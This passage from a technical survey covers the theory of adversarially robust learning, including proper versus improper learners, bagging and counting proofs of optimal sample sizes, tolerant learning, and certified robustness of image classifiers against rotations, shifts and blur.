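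In multi-distribution learning, the learner has to do well on k unrelated distributions. The sample size it needs grows in proportion to k, whereas in Montasser and colleagues' result it grows only with log k. They point out that the sample sizes differ because the problems differ, not because their algorithm is better. A learner who knows the k transformations can turn each training example into k examples, while in multi-distribution learning it has to collect data from every distribution separately. The smaller sample size depends on knowing 𝒯 exactly, and in security the attacker may well use a transformation that the developer did not list.

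An earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, assumes that some features of an input cause its label and that the transformations change only the other features. Under this assumption, a learner can find a model with the best possible worst-case performance using data from a single source and the full set of such transformations, or even just a suitable subset of them.

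Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, drop the assumption that transformations relate the distributions. Their learner receives data from a random sample of distributions and must achieve an error of at most τ on all but a share γ of the distributions it might encounter. If some predictor in H achieves an error of τ − α on all of them, the number of distributions the learner has to sample depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension. For a class of VC dimension d, this quantity is at most of order d·log(1/α), however many distributions there are. For attacks, this means that a developer could train on a random sample of stickers instead of all of them and still be protected against most of the rest. The remaining share γ matters little if the sticker is chosen at random, but an attacker who knows the predictor can search for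 a sticker in that share.

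## Learning when the attacker sees each input first

Against a per-input attacker, the learner has to keep the robust risk low. As in the argument for committed attackers, the learner can try to show that every predictor's training error is close to its true error, then pick the predictor with the lowest training error. Here that learning rule is RERM. The robust loss of h equals 1 on a pair (x, y) if some z in U(x) makes h err, and 0 otherwise. If the class of these loss functions has a finite VC dimension, RERM works with a number of examples proportional to that dimension.

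Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that this plan can fail. The loss class can have an arbitrarily large VC dimension even if H has VC dimension 1, and for some such H no proper learner succeeds, however many examples it gets. They also gave an improper learner that works for every H of finite VC dimension and every U, but their bound on the number of examples it needs could be exponential in that dimension. Two papers from August and September 2026 lowered the bound to the level of ordinary learning.

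### A class that defeats every proper learner

One part of the 2019 construction uses 300 inputs whose perturbation sets, the balls of radius r around them, don't overlap. For every set P of 100 of these inputs, H contains a predictor h_P. It outputs 0 at 100 weak spots, one inside the ball around each input in P, and 1 everywhere else. No two predictors share a weak spot, and none of the 300 inputs is a weak spot.

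This class has VC dimension 1 because no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels. If both inputs are weak spots of the same predictor, they always get the same label. If they are weak spots of different predictors, no predictor labels both 0.

As in the earlier example with 300 base points, 200 of the inputs occur, all with label 1, and h_P is perfect if P consists of the other 100. After 100 different examples, about 9 × 10⁵⁸ predictors have zero robust training error, and RERM may return any of them. By the same argument as before, its robust risk averages 25%, and no other proper learner can do better. For the general version, with m examples and 2m inputs that occur, Montasser and colleagues prove that some distribution gives the learner a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

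With more than 100 examples, the learner would see more of the 200 inputs and do better. The full construction prevents this by combining such classes for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with its own 3m inputs. Every predictor answers 0 on the inputs that belong to other values of m, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a predictor from the class for the wrong m. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, and for every sample size there is a distribution on which a proper learner fails.

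Within one part of the class, every predictor labels all the untampered inputs correctly, so ordinary errors don't cause this failure. No two predictors share a weak spot, so at most one of any three different predictors can be wrong at a given point. Their majority vote therefore outputs 1 everywhere and has zero robust risk, but it isn't in H.

For some classes, the learner doesn't need to output a predictor outside H. For example, the majority vote of several threshold rules is itself a threshold rule, placed at the median. Hanneke and Shaeiri cover such cases with the projection number. It is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of predictors in H, some member of H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. For thresholds, k is 2. If k is finite and H contains a perfect predictor, a proper learner needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε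 examples.

### The improper learner of 2019

The 2019 learner also ends in a vote, but takes a long route to it.

1. It runs RERM on every subset of the training set whose size is a certain multiple of d = vc(H). This takes on the order of m^d runs.
2. It adds every allowed alteration of every training example to the data. Where two alterations with the same label fool exactly the same RERM predictors, it keeps only one, which leaves a finite set.
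3. It applies boosting. In each round it picks a predictor whose weighted error on this set is below 1/3, then shifts weight towards the points that the predictor gets wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen predictors are right at every point, so their vote has zero robust training error.
4. It keeps only a small selection of the chosen predictors, just large enough for the vote to stay correct everywhere.

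The size of this selection depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which exchanges the roles of inputs and predictors. It is the size of the largest set of predictors in H such that, for every subset, there is an input to which exactly the predictors in that subset assign 1. For thresholds, d* is 1, because if s < t, no input gets 1 from the rule at t and 0 from the rule at s. For intervals, d* is 2, because the six endpoints of three intervals divide the line into at most seven regions, which is too few for the eight possible combinations of answers from three predictors.

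The dual dimension is always below 2^(d+1). For linear classifiers it is of the same order as d, but for some classes it reaches 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 when d = 10.

The final vote contains on the order of d* predictors, each trained on the order of d examples, so about k = d·d* examples determine it. It is robustly correct on all m training examples. If a vote built from k particular examples had a robust risk above ε, it would be correct on the other m − k with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples in order, so a misleading vote is unlikely once m is somewhat larger than k/ε. Up to logarithmic factors, d·d*/ε examples are therefore enough when H contains a perfect predictor, and d·d*/ε² are enough in general. With d = 10, the factor d·d* can be as large as 20,470, while the corresponding factor in ordinary learning is 10. Montasser and colleagues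 left open whether the true dependence on d is linear.

### How a vote swaps the maximum and the average

In August 2026 Montasser proved that it is linear, using bagging, the standard method of voting over resamples described earlier. The learner repeats three steps N times, where N is of order d* + log(1/δ). It picks a random length t between n/4 and n − 1, where n is the number of training examples, draws t examples with replacement from the first t, and runs RERM on the draw. If H contains a predictor with zero robust risk, the vote has a robust risk of at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, so on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for a robust risk of ε.

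Let f_S be the predictor that RERM returns on a random training set S. The average robust risk of a single run is

E over (x, y) of [ average over S of ( sup over z in U(x) of 1{f_S(z) ≠ y} ) ].

The attacker sees f_S and picks z to suit it. In the 2019 class, each f_S has its own weak spots, so this quantity doesn't tend to zero as the training set grows. Against a vote over many runs, the attacker has to find one z that fools at least half of the predictors together. The relevant quantity has the maximum outside the average over S:

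E over (x, y) of [ sup over z in U(x) of ( average over S of 1{f_S(z) ≠ y} ) ].

If the vote errs at some z in U(x), the inner average at z is at least 1/2, so the robust risk of the vote is at most twice the second quantity.

Montasser bounds the second quantity by reducing the problem to one with a committed attacker. For each x, let φ(x) be the point of U(x) that fools the largest share of the predictors f_S (or nearly the largest, if no maximum exists). The map φ depends on the data distribution and the RERM rule, but not on which training set the learner drew. Composing every predictor in H with φ can't raise the VC dimension above d. RERM makes no errors on the altered training examples, since φ(x) is an allowed alteration of x. This leaves ordinary learning on data altered by φ, for which classical bounds give an average error of order (d/n)·log(n/d). A sharper recent bound, on the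 average of the squared share of fooled predictors, removes the logarithm.

In practice the learner has only one training set, so it trains on resamples of that set instead of fresh training sets. Each resample omits a given example with probability at least about 1/e, or 37%. This is often enough to relate the vote on the resamples to the ideal vote over fresh training sets.

### The counting proof

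Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same bound independently in September 2026 with a proof that uses little more than counting. Their method, binomial bagging, runs RERM on every subset of the training set and takes the majority vote of all 2^m results.

Let S be a sample of m labelled examples on which some predictor in H makes no robust errors. For a set A of indices, let h_A be the predictor that RERM returns on the examples in A. Let E be the set of examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) for which the vote formed from the other m − 1 examples gives an answer other than yᵢ on some z in U(xᵢ), and let q be the size of E. The claim is that q ≤ 60d for every m.

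For each i in E, we choose one point zᵢ in U(xᵢ) at which the vote without example i is wrong. We call zᵢ the witness for i and keep it fixed for the rest of the proof.

- If A contains i, then h_A is right at zᵢ. A perfect predictor for the sample exists, so RERM makes no robust errors on the examples it was given.
- Of the 2^(m−1) sets that omit i, at least half yield a predictor that is wrong at zᵢ, because otherwise the vote would have been right there. This makes at least a quarter of all 2^m sets.

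**Many subsets make many errors.** Let e(A) be the number of witnesses that h_A gets wrong. Each of the q witnesses is wrong for at least a quarter of the sets, so the average of e(A) over all sets is at least q/4. Let g be the share of sets with e(A) ≥ q/5. Such a set has at most q errors and any other set fewer than q/5, so

q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5,

which gives g ≥ 1/16. At least one set in sixteen yields a predictor that is wrong at a fifth or more of the witnesses.

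**One error pattern forces omissions.** The error pattern of h_A is the list of witnesses it gets wrong. Every h_A belongs to H, so by the Sauer-Shelah-Perles lemma the number M of different patterns is at most (eq/d)^d if q ≥ d. At least 2^m/16 sets A have e(A) ≥ q/5, so at least 2^m/(16M) of these sets must share the same pattern.

Call the number of errors in this pattern r, which is at least q/5. A set that produces the pattern can't contain any of the r corresponding examples, since RERM would have been right at their witnesses. Only 2^(m−r) sets omit all r examples, which is at most 2^(m−q/5). Comparing the two counts gives

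2^m/(16M) ≤ 2^(m−q/5), or 2^(q/5) ≤ 16M ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The inequality bounds q because its left side grows exponentially in q, while its right side grows only like a power of q. Setting x = q/d and taking the d-th root of both sides gives 2^(x/5) ≤ 16·e·x. At x = 60 the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, and the gap widens as x increases, so q must be less than 60d. If d = 0, H contains only one predictor, which is perfect on the sample, and q is 0.

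With d = 10 and 6,000 examples, the vote makes at most 600 leave-one-out mistakes, or 10%. Suppose, for contradiction, that q were 600. Then a sixteenth of all sets would get at least 120 witnesses wrong. Those sets would have at most about 1.3 × 10²² patterns among them, so at least 5 in every 10²⁴ of all sets would have the same pattern. But every set with that pattern must omit the same 120 or more examples, and fewer than one set in 10³⁶ does. The constant 60 works for every d, but for d = 10 the same contradiction already arises at about 350 mistakes, or 6%.

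The proof works for a U(x) of any size or shape, even an infinite one, because it uses only one point per example. These witnesses have to stay fixed as A varies, since if each h_A could be tested at its own worst point, the error patterns would belong to the robust loss class, whose VC dimension may be infinite.

### From left-out examples to new data

The examples are independent draws from D, so a vote trained on m − 1 of them is as likely to make a mistake on the left-out example as on a new one. Its expected robust risk therefore equals the expected share of leave-one-out mistakes, which is at most 60d/m. In the example, training on 5,999 examples gives an expected robust risk of at most 10%.

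A bound on the expected risk doesn't rule out an occasional bad result. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri form a separate vote from the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, then take the majority of these votes. The majority's robust risk is at most twice the average robust risk of the votes. The resulting bound is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m.

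If no predictor in H is perfect, a vote with a fixed majority threshold can double the error. This does little harm when the error is near zero, but it is harmful when the best predictor in H has a robust risk of 20%. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore use the share of predictors that answer 1 as a score, and learn the threshold it must reach for the final answer to be 1. They use the first two thirds of the data to produce an averaged score and the last third to select the threshold.

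Suppose the attacker can push an example's score at most a distance p from its correct label. If the label is 0 and p = 0.3, the example is misclassified only for thresholds up to 0.3. A threshold drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1 therefore errs on the example with probability exactly p, so some threshold has an error rate no higher than the average of p over all examples. Finding a good threshold takes little data, since thresholds have VC dimension 1.

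Let R* be the lowest robust risk in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's robust risk is at most

R* + C·( √(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ),

where C is a universal constant. If R* is 0, this gives the bound for the perfect case again. In general, (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples suffice up to a constant, and fewer if R* is small. At R* = 1%, the square root is a tenth of its value at R* = 100%. Montasser's bound for the imperfect case has an extra factor of log²n under the root.

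Both of Hanneke and Shaeiri's rates are optimal because ordinary learning is the special case where the attacker can't change anything, with U(x) containing only x, so its known lower bounds apply. Robustness therefore requires no additional data for the worst-case distribution, though it can for a particular one. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and others on data from two Gaussian clouds in p dimensions, where a constant number of examples suffices for ordinary accuracy but robust accuracy takes at least on the order of √p/log p. This is consistent with the optimal rates because they concern the hardest distribution for each class, and ordinary learning is unusually easy on these clouds.

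A particular U can also make learning much easier than the bound implies. If H contains all predictors and the attacker may replace x with any input, d is infinite, but one example is enough in the perfect case. This is because a predictor without robust errors must give every input the same label, and that label is the one in the example.

### How many RERM runs a learner needs

Running RERM on all 2^m subsets is impractical even for small m. A random selection of subsets gives nearly the same vote, and both 2026 methods need on the order of d* runs, plus logarithmic terms. When d = 10, d* is at most 2,047. The 2019 learner used on the order of m^d runs, which is about 6 × 10³⁷ for 6,000 examples. Bagging can also do all its runs in parallel, whereas boosting must finish each round before starting the next.

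In ordinary learning, a vote over the predictors from three ERM runs is enough to be optimal. Montasser proves that no fixed number of RERM runs is enough for robust learning in general. For every d and every number of examples, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner limited to d* − 1 RERM runs has a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds however the learner combines the results, provided it knows the class only through the predictors that RERM returns.

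With d = 1 and d* = 3, the learner gets two runs. Suppose they return f₁ and f₂. The construction includes one input that f₁ labels 0 and every other predictor labels 1, and another that f₂ labels 1 and every other predictor labels 0. On both inputs f₁ outputs 0 and f₂ outputs 1, so the learner can't tell which is which. The perfect predictor, which RERM has probably not returned, labels the first input 1 and the second 0. The learner therefore errs about half the time when the attacker uses such inputs. More training examples don't help, because for any sample size the construction can be made large enough that RERM probably won't return the perfect predictor.

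The bound applies to the worst-case hypothesis classes. For linear classifiers, d* is of order d, so a developer with an exact RERM would need a number of runs proportional to the number of input features.

### What follows for committed attackers

Neither 2026 paper covers committed attackers. But by the earlier inference, both learners also work against them if 𝒯 is countable and some predictor in H is perfect. The number of examples they need then depends on vc(H) instead of vc(H∘𝒯). For a safety filter, that number doesn't grow with the length of the suffix the attacker may append.

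When the attacker has uncountably many transformations, the robust risk can be 1 even if the committed risk is 0. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and for every number s in that interval the attacker has a transformation that moves the input s to a point where h errs and leaves all other inputs alone. Each transformation affects a single input, which has probability zero, so the committed risk of h is 0. Its robust risk is 1 because the per-input attacker can choose s = x for each input x.

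If OPT is above zero, the agnostic theorem doesn't carry over, because its benchmark is the lowest robust risk in H. With N transformations, it still guarantees a committed risk of at most N·OPT + ε. For 10 possible stickers and an OPT of 0.1%, this bound is a useful 1% + ε, but for 10⁹⁴ suffixes it is useful only if OPT is practically zero. The 2026 theorems therefore leave open whether an improper learner can match OPT itself without depending on vc(H∘𝒯).

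### What the theorems assume

These guarantees are relative to the best predictor in H. Both learners also use RERM as a black box. An exact RERM must find the best predictor in H while checking every member of U(x) for every training example, and nobody can do this efficiently for neural networks in general. Adversarial training only approximates it. The counting proof needs an exact RERM because the predictor must be correct at the witness of every retained example. If training overlooks some alterations, the predictor may be wrong at one of these witnesses, so we can no longer tell from its errors which examples were omitted.

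An efficient ordinary learner isn't enough to close this gap. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) cites a result by Bubeck and others that, under plausible assumptions about computation, some problems are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but intractable to learn robustly. The paper's method builds a robust learner by repeatedly calling any ordinary one. The number of calls grows with the square of log |U|, where |U| is the largest number of alterations allowed for one input, and Montasser and colleagues prove that at least on the order of log |U| calls are sometimes unavoidable. For the 20-token suffixes, log₂|U| is about 312 and its square about 97,000. But the method also lists every altered copy of every training example, which is impossible for 10⁹⁴ suffixes.

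In practice, long adversarial training can keep lowering the robust training loss while robust accuracy on new data gets worse, a problem researchers call robust overfitting. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote over adversarially trained models, each trained on a random half of the data, would reduce it. This test would show whether the method tolerates an approximate RERM.

### Tolerant learning

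Tolerant learning relaxes the benchmark by comparing the learner, whose attacker may move x by at most r, with the best predictor in H against a slightly stronger attacker, who may move x by (1 + γ)r. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, show that one RERM run and a smoothing step are enough for this when some predictor in H is perfect against the stronger attacker. The learner runs RERM for the larger radius to obtain h, then gives each point z h's majority label over the ball of radius γr around z, much as randomized smoothing averages over noise.

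If the smoothed predictor is wrong at some z within r of x, then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z, which lies inside the larger ball around x. So h is wrong on at least a ½·(γ/(1 + γ))^p fraction of the larger ball in p dimensions. Isolated points where h is wrong, like those in the 2019 class, no longer matter because they have no volume.

In high dimensions even this share becomes extremely small, and the bound on the number of examples contains the term d·p·log(1 + 1/γ). For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels and γ = 0.1, the factor p·ln(1 + 1/γ) is about 361,000. Montasser's theorem removes this factor. A predictor that is perfect against the stronger attacker is also perfect against the weaker one, so bagging needs only on the order of d/ε examples, without any tolerance. Smoothing's remaining advantage is computational, since it takes one RERM run instead of about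 d*.

Ashtiani and colleagues prove that for any upper limit on γ there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with the easier benchmark that tolerance provides. They call their own learner "almost proper" because it outputs a smoothed version of a predictor in H.

### Unknown perturbation sets

All the learners so far are given U. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, ask what a learner can do given only a tool for attacking predictors. One such tool, a perfect attack oracle, takes a predictor and a labelled example, and either confirms that no allowed alteration fools the predictor or returns one that does.

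Montasser and colleagues show that a class is learnable with a perfect attack oracle exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, so finite VC dimension is no longer enough. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best learner can be forced to make when inputs arrive one at a time in the worst order and some rule in H labels them all correctly. Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing inputs in the middle of the interval where the threshold may still lie. With only 1,024 possible thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is 10. Montasser and colleagues' most data-efficient method needed a number of oracle calls exponential in d and d*. Bagging reduces this to a polynomial in d and d*, multiplied by the Littlestone dimension.

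Real attack programs may miss alterations that exist. A learner that trains with one can still obtain a guarantee, but only against future attacks by the same, unchanged program. In the 2021 paper's setting for an attacker who adapts, the learner can update its predictor after every successful attack. The paper's upper and lower bounds on the total number of successful attacks both depend on the Littlestone dimension, but the gap between them may be exponential.

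## Images that are rotated, shifted or blurred

A certificate, unlike a learning bound, shows that a particular input is safe. Researchers can compute certificates for some common image transformations, even though these change every pixel. One or two numbers are enough to describe a rotation, a shift, a blur or a change of brightness. The transformation class is then 𝒯 = {T_α : α in S}, where α is the parameter and S is the range the attacker can choose from, such as all angles from −30° to 30°.

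These simple changes can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) tested an ordinary classifier on photos from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. It classified 74.4% of them correctly, but only 18.4% when an attacker could raise or lower the brightness by up to 40%. Moderate changes plausibly preserve the correct label, since a car rotated by 10° is still a car, but large ones can change it, as when a handwritten 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9.

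As in the rose hip example, a limit on pixel changes describes such attacks poorly. A color photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.4 to every value moves the photo a Euclidean distance of 0.4·√150,528, or about 155, but changes the brightness parameter by only 0.4.

A small parameter space is also easy to cover with a grid. A grid of 601 angles covers the range from −30° to 30° in steps of 0.1°, while a grid with two levels for each of the 150,528 pixel values would contain 2^150,528 images. Testing a grid of angles proves nothing about the angles in between, so a certificate of robustness needs a further argument that covers them.

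### The Gaussian certificate

Randomized smoothing gives a robustness guarantee by adding noise to the transformation's parameter. Take an ordinary classifier h and an image x with correct label y, and let T_ε be the transformation with parameter ε. The smoothed classifier g draws many random values of ε, runs h on each transformed image T_ε(x) and returns the most common output. Suppose ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and let p_A be the probability that h outputs y on T_ε(x).

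Now an attacker replaces x with T_α(x), where α has length d. If transformations add up, so that T_ε(T_α(x)) = T_{α+ε}(x), then h receives x transformed by α + ε, and the attack only moves the center of the noise from 0 to α. Let p_adv be the lowest possible probability of the answer y after this move.

1. Call the two noise densities p (centered at 0) and q (centered at α). At a parameter value z, their ratio is q(z)/p(z) = exp((2z·α − d²)/(2σ²)). It depends only on how far z lies in the direction of α.
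2. The values of z at which h answers y form a region with probability p_A under p. Its probability under q is smallest if it contains the points with the lowest ratios. Otherwise, exchanging some of its points for points with lower ratios and the same total probability under p would reduce its probability under q.
3. The worst region is therefore a half-space, containing every z whose component in the direction of α is below some threshold t. Under p this component is Gaussian with mean 0, so Φ(t/σ) = p_A, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives t = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).
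4. Under q the same component has mean d, so the half-space has probability Φ((t − d)/σ).

Substituting t gives

p_adv = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this formula in 2019 for noise added to pixels. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derive it as a knapsack problem, in which each z adds p(z) to one total and q(z) to another, and the aim is to bring the first total to p_A while keeping the second as small as possible. They also explain that no method that knows only p_A can guarantee more, because a classifier that answers y exactly on the half-space is consistent with p_A and attains the bound.

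The smoothed answer stays y as long as p_adv exceeds 1/2, which holds when d < σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). For shifts with p_A = 0.99 and noise of σ = 10 pixels, the limit on d is 10 × 2.326, or about 23 pixels.

| Length of the attacker's shift | Guaranteed probability of the answer y |
|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 99% |
| 10 pixels | 91% |
| 20 pixels | 63% |
| 23 pixels | 51% |
| 25 pixels | 43% |

The certificate covers all shifts of up to 23 pixels in any direction. For the brightness attack, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives a certified radius of 0.4 when p_A exceeds Φ(1), or 84%.

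Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network. Li and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 random draws and use a lower bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so there is a small chance that the certificate is false. The number of draws also limits the radius. Even if h is right on every draw, the lower bound is only 0.99993, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

This limit explains why they certified 0% of ImageNet images for shifts of up to 100 pixels when they used noise of 20 pixels. The largest possible radius at that noise level is about 76 pixels. They certified 50.0% with noise of 30 pixels and 55.4% with noise of 40. More noise increases the largest possible radius, but h then has to recognize images that the noise has changed more.

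### Which transformations add up

Brightness changes add up, since adding 0.1 and then 0.2 to every pixel is the same as adding 0.3. This fails if software clips values to the valid range. A pixel at 0.8 that gains 0.4 is clipped to 1, and subtracting 0.4 then gives 0.6 rather than the original 0.8. Li and colleagues' certificates apply to changes without clipping. With brightness noise, they certified 70.0% of ImageNet photos against the 40% attack, and the smoothed classifier classified 72.2% correctly without an attack.

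Shifts are additive, meaning that two in a row equal a single shift by their sum, if pixels that leave the image on one side return on the other. Li and colleagues also treat shifts as additive when software fills the empty strip by reflecting the image, but this isn't strictly correct. A row of pixels a, b, c, d becomes a, a, b, c after a shift to the right and a, b, c, c after a shift back, so d is lost. Their figures for shifts therefore rest on an assumption that reflection satisfies only approximately. For whole-pixel shifts, a defender can avoid the problem by running the classifier on every shift, since there are only 1,257 of length 20 pixels or less. This gives an exact answer however the strip is filled.

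Blurring an image with a Gaussian of variance α and then with one of variance β is the same as blurring it once with variance α + β. Variance can't be negative, so Li and colleagues draw the variance z of the random blur from an exponential distribution with mean s. The likelihood-ratio argument still works, but the ratio now has only two values. It is 0 for z below α, where the attacked noise has zero density, and e^(α/s) for z above α. The worst-case region includes all values of z below α before any above it, which gives p_adv = 1 − e^(α/s)·(1 − p_A). With p_A = 0.99 and s = 10, the certificate holds up to α = 10·ln 50, or about 39, which corresponds to a blur width of √39, or about 6 pixels. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 51.6% of images for blurs up to 6 pixels wide.

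Rotating an image by two arbitrary angles in turn doesn't give the same result as rotating it once by their sum, because rotated pixels land between the points of the pixel grid. Software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones, a method called bilinear interpolation. A second rotation averages values that are already averages, so rotating by 15° twice gives a blurrier image than rotating by 30° once. Repeated half-pixel shifts also blur the image. A single bright pixel with value 1 becomes two pixels with value 0.5 after one half-pixel shift, and three pixels with values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 after another, whereas a single shift by a whole pixel leaves one pixel with value 1. If an attacker rotates x by 15°, the smoothed classifier rotates the result again and averages over images that never occur among the single rotations of x, so p_A doesn't limit h's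 errors on them.

### Covering a range of angles

Li and colleagues' method, transformation-specific smoothing or TSS, deals with rotation by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels instead of the angle. Pixel noise does add up, so the formula applies, with d now the Euclidean distance between two images. The method has three steps:

1. Rotate x by N evenly spaced angles in the attacker's range and compute a certified radius around each rotated image. Let R be the smallest of these radii.
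2. Find an upper bound M on the distance from any rotation of x in the range to the nearest of the N images.
3. If the smoothed classifier gives the correct answer on all N images and M < R, the certificate covers the whole range.

With p_A = 0.99 and pixel noise of 0.5, R is about 1.16. Spread over 150,528 values, this is a typical change of 0.003 per value, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale, so the N angles must lie very close together.

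To bound M, Li and colleagues place a second, finer grid between neighboring angles and compute the image distances there. They bound the distances between the finer grid's points with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. The finer grid takes little computation because it needs only image arithmetic, while each of the N main angles requires up to 10,000 runs of the network. Certifying one ImageNet photo still took about 200 to 2,000 seconds.

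The pixel noise also reduces accuracy without an attack. For rotations of up to 30° on ImageNet, noise of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 gave certified accuracies of 9.8%, 30.4% and 20.0%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 55.6% to 46.2% and then 32.2%. With noise of 0.5, the smoothed classifier was 37.8% accurate under the strongest rotation attack that Li and colleagues tried, and the undefended classifier was 37.0% accurate, so smoothing provided a provable guarantee but hardly improved measured robustness. When the attack changed the image's scale by up to 30%, the undefended classifier was more accurate, at 49.8% compared with 36.4% for the smoothed one.

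### Bounding every pixel

The main alternative leaves the network unchanged and calculates which outputs are possible. A verifier starts with bounds on each pixel and uses them to calculate bounds for each layer in turn. If the correct class has the highest score for every input within the pixel bounds, the image has a deterministic certificate, which has no sampling error.

The simplest pixel bounds are intervals, but they ignore that all pixels share one rotation angle. If one pixel darkens from 1 to 0.3 during a rotation while another brightens from 0.3 to 1, intervals also allow both to be 0.3 at once. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, account for the shared angle by bounding each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle. Their system, DeepG, finds these functions by sampling and then corrects them.

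In the DeepG paper's example, one pixel of a handwritten digit has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The best line below these five points is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. At φ = 0 this line gives 1.07, but no pixel value exceeds 1, so the line is not a valid lower bound for the whole range from 0 to π/4. DeepG therefore searches for the largest amount by which the line exceeds the pixel value, using a bound on the slope to rule out larger violations between the points it checks. It finds 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the line by 0.10. The new line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

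Li and colleagues compared their method with DeepG and with interval bounds on two smaller datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small color photos of CIFAR-10. These were the certified accuracies at the time:

| Attack | Intervals | DeepG | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | at most 6.0% | at most 85.8% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, scaling up to 30% | 16.4% | 85.0% | 97.2% |
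| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 20.2% | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 0.0% | 10.6% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 30% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.8% |

The first-row figures for intervals and DeepG come from rotations of up to 30°, an easier test. Neither of these methods could handle ImageNet.

Deterministic methods have since become tighter and much faster. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, replaced each straight line with several connected segments, which resolved up to 32% more cases. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, kept the straight lines but found them faster. They proved that the best line touches at least one sampled point, so a direct formula can replace DeepG's optimization program and handle all pixels in parallel on a graphics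 processor. They also replaced the step-by-step search for the largest violation with a fixed grid.

On MNIST with rotations of up to 30°, the Super-DeepG system certified 98% of images, which was every image the network classified correctly. It took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG on an ordinary processor. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, it certified 65% of images in 1.9 seconds each, and the network's ordinary accuracy was 74%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network not specially trained for rotations.

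The 65% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 70.6% that Li and colleagues reached with smoothing, but these figures don't show which method is better. The networks differed, and Cohen and colleagues used only 100 images, which gives a sampling error of about nine percentage points in either direction.

Much of the improvement comes from splitting the range of angles, because straight lines fit a pixel's value well over one degree but badly over many. Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of MNIST images when they divided the range into 6° pieces, and 98% with 1° pieces. Halving the width of the pieces in every parameter doubles the work when there is one parameter and multiplies it by 64 when there are six.

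In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended the method to flat scenes, such as traffic signs and runways, seen from a changing viewpoint. They varied one of the camera's six parameters at a time, three for position and three for orientation. They certified 76% of MNIST images when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1°, 25% at up to 5° and none at up to 10°. For traffic-sign networks, they certified no images under turns of up to 5° or movements of up to a meter, although 178 of the checks ran out of time. For a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of images under movements of up to 10 cm and 1% under rotations of up to 1°.

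Loose bounds may partly explain the low figures. Durand and colleagues mention splitting the range as the usual remedy, and the MNIST results of Cohen and colleagues suggest that it could help considerably. The networks also weren't trained against camera motion, and such training might help.

### Learning when transformations form a group

A developer who knows that rotation doesn't change the label can also use that fact during training, and might then need fewer examples. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) study how many fewer, mainly for transformations that form a group. In a group, applying two transformations in a row gives a member of the group, and every member has an inverse in the group that undoes it. Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group, as do shifts that wrap around. Rotations of up to 30° don't, since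 two of them can add up to 60°. Blurs don't either, since no blur can undo another.

The orbit of an image is the set of all images that the group can turn it into. Orbits never partly overlap, so they divide all possible images into separate families, and the correct label is the same throughout each family that contains a natural image. Shao and colleagues use this to define two variants of the VC dimension of H:

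- The dimension across orbits, VC_ao, is the largest number of images from different orbits that H can label in every possible way.
- The dimension of orbits, VC_o, counts only labelings by predictors that give each of the chosen images the same label as the rest of its orbit.

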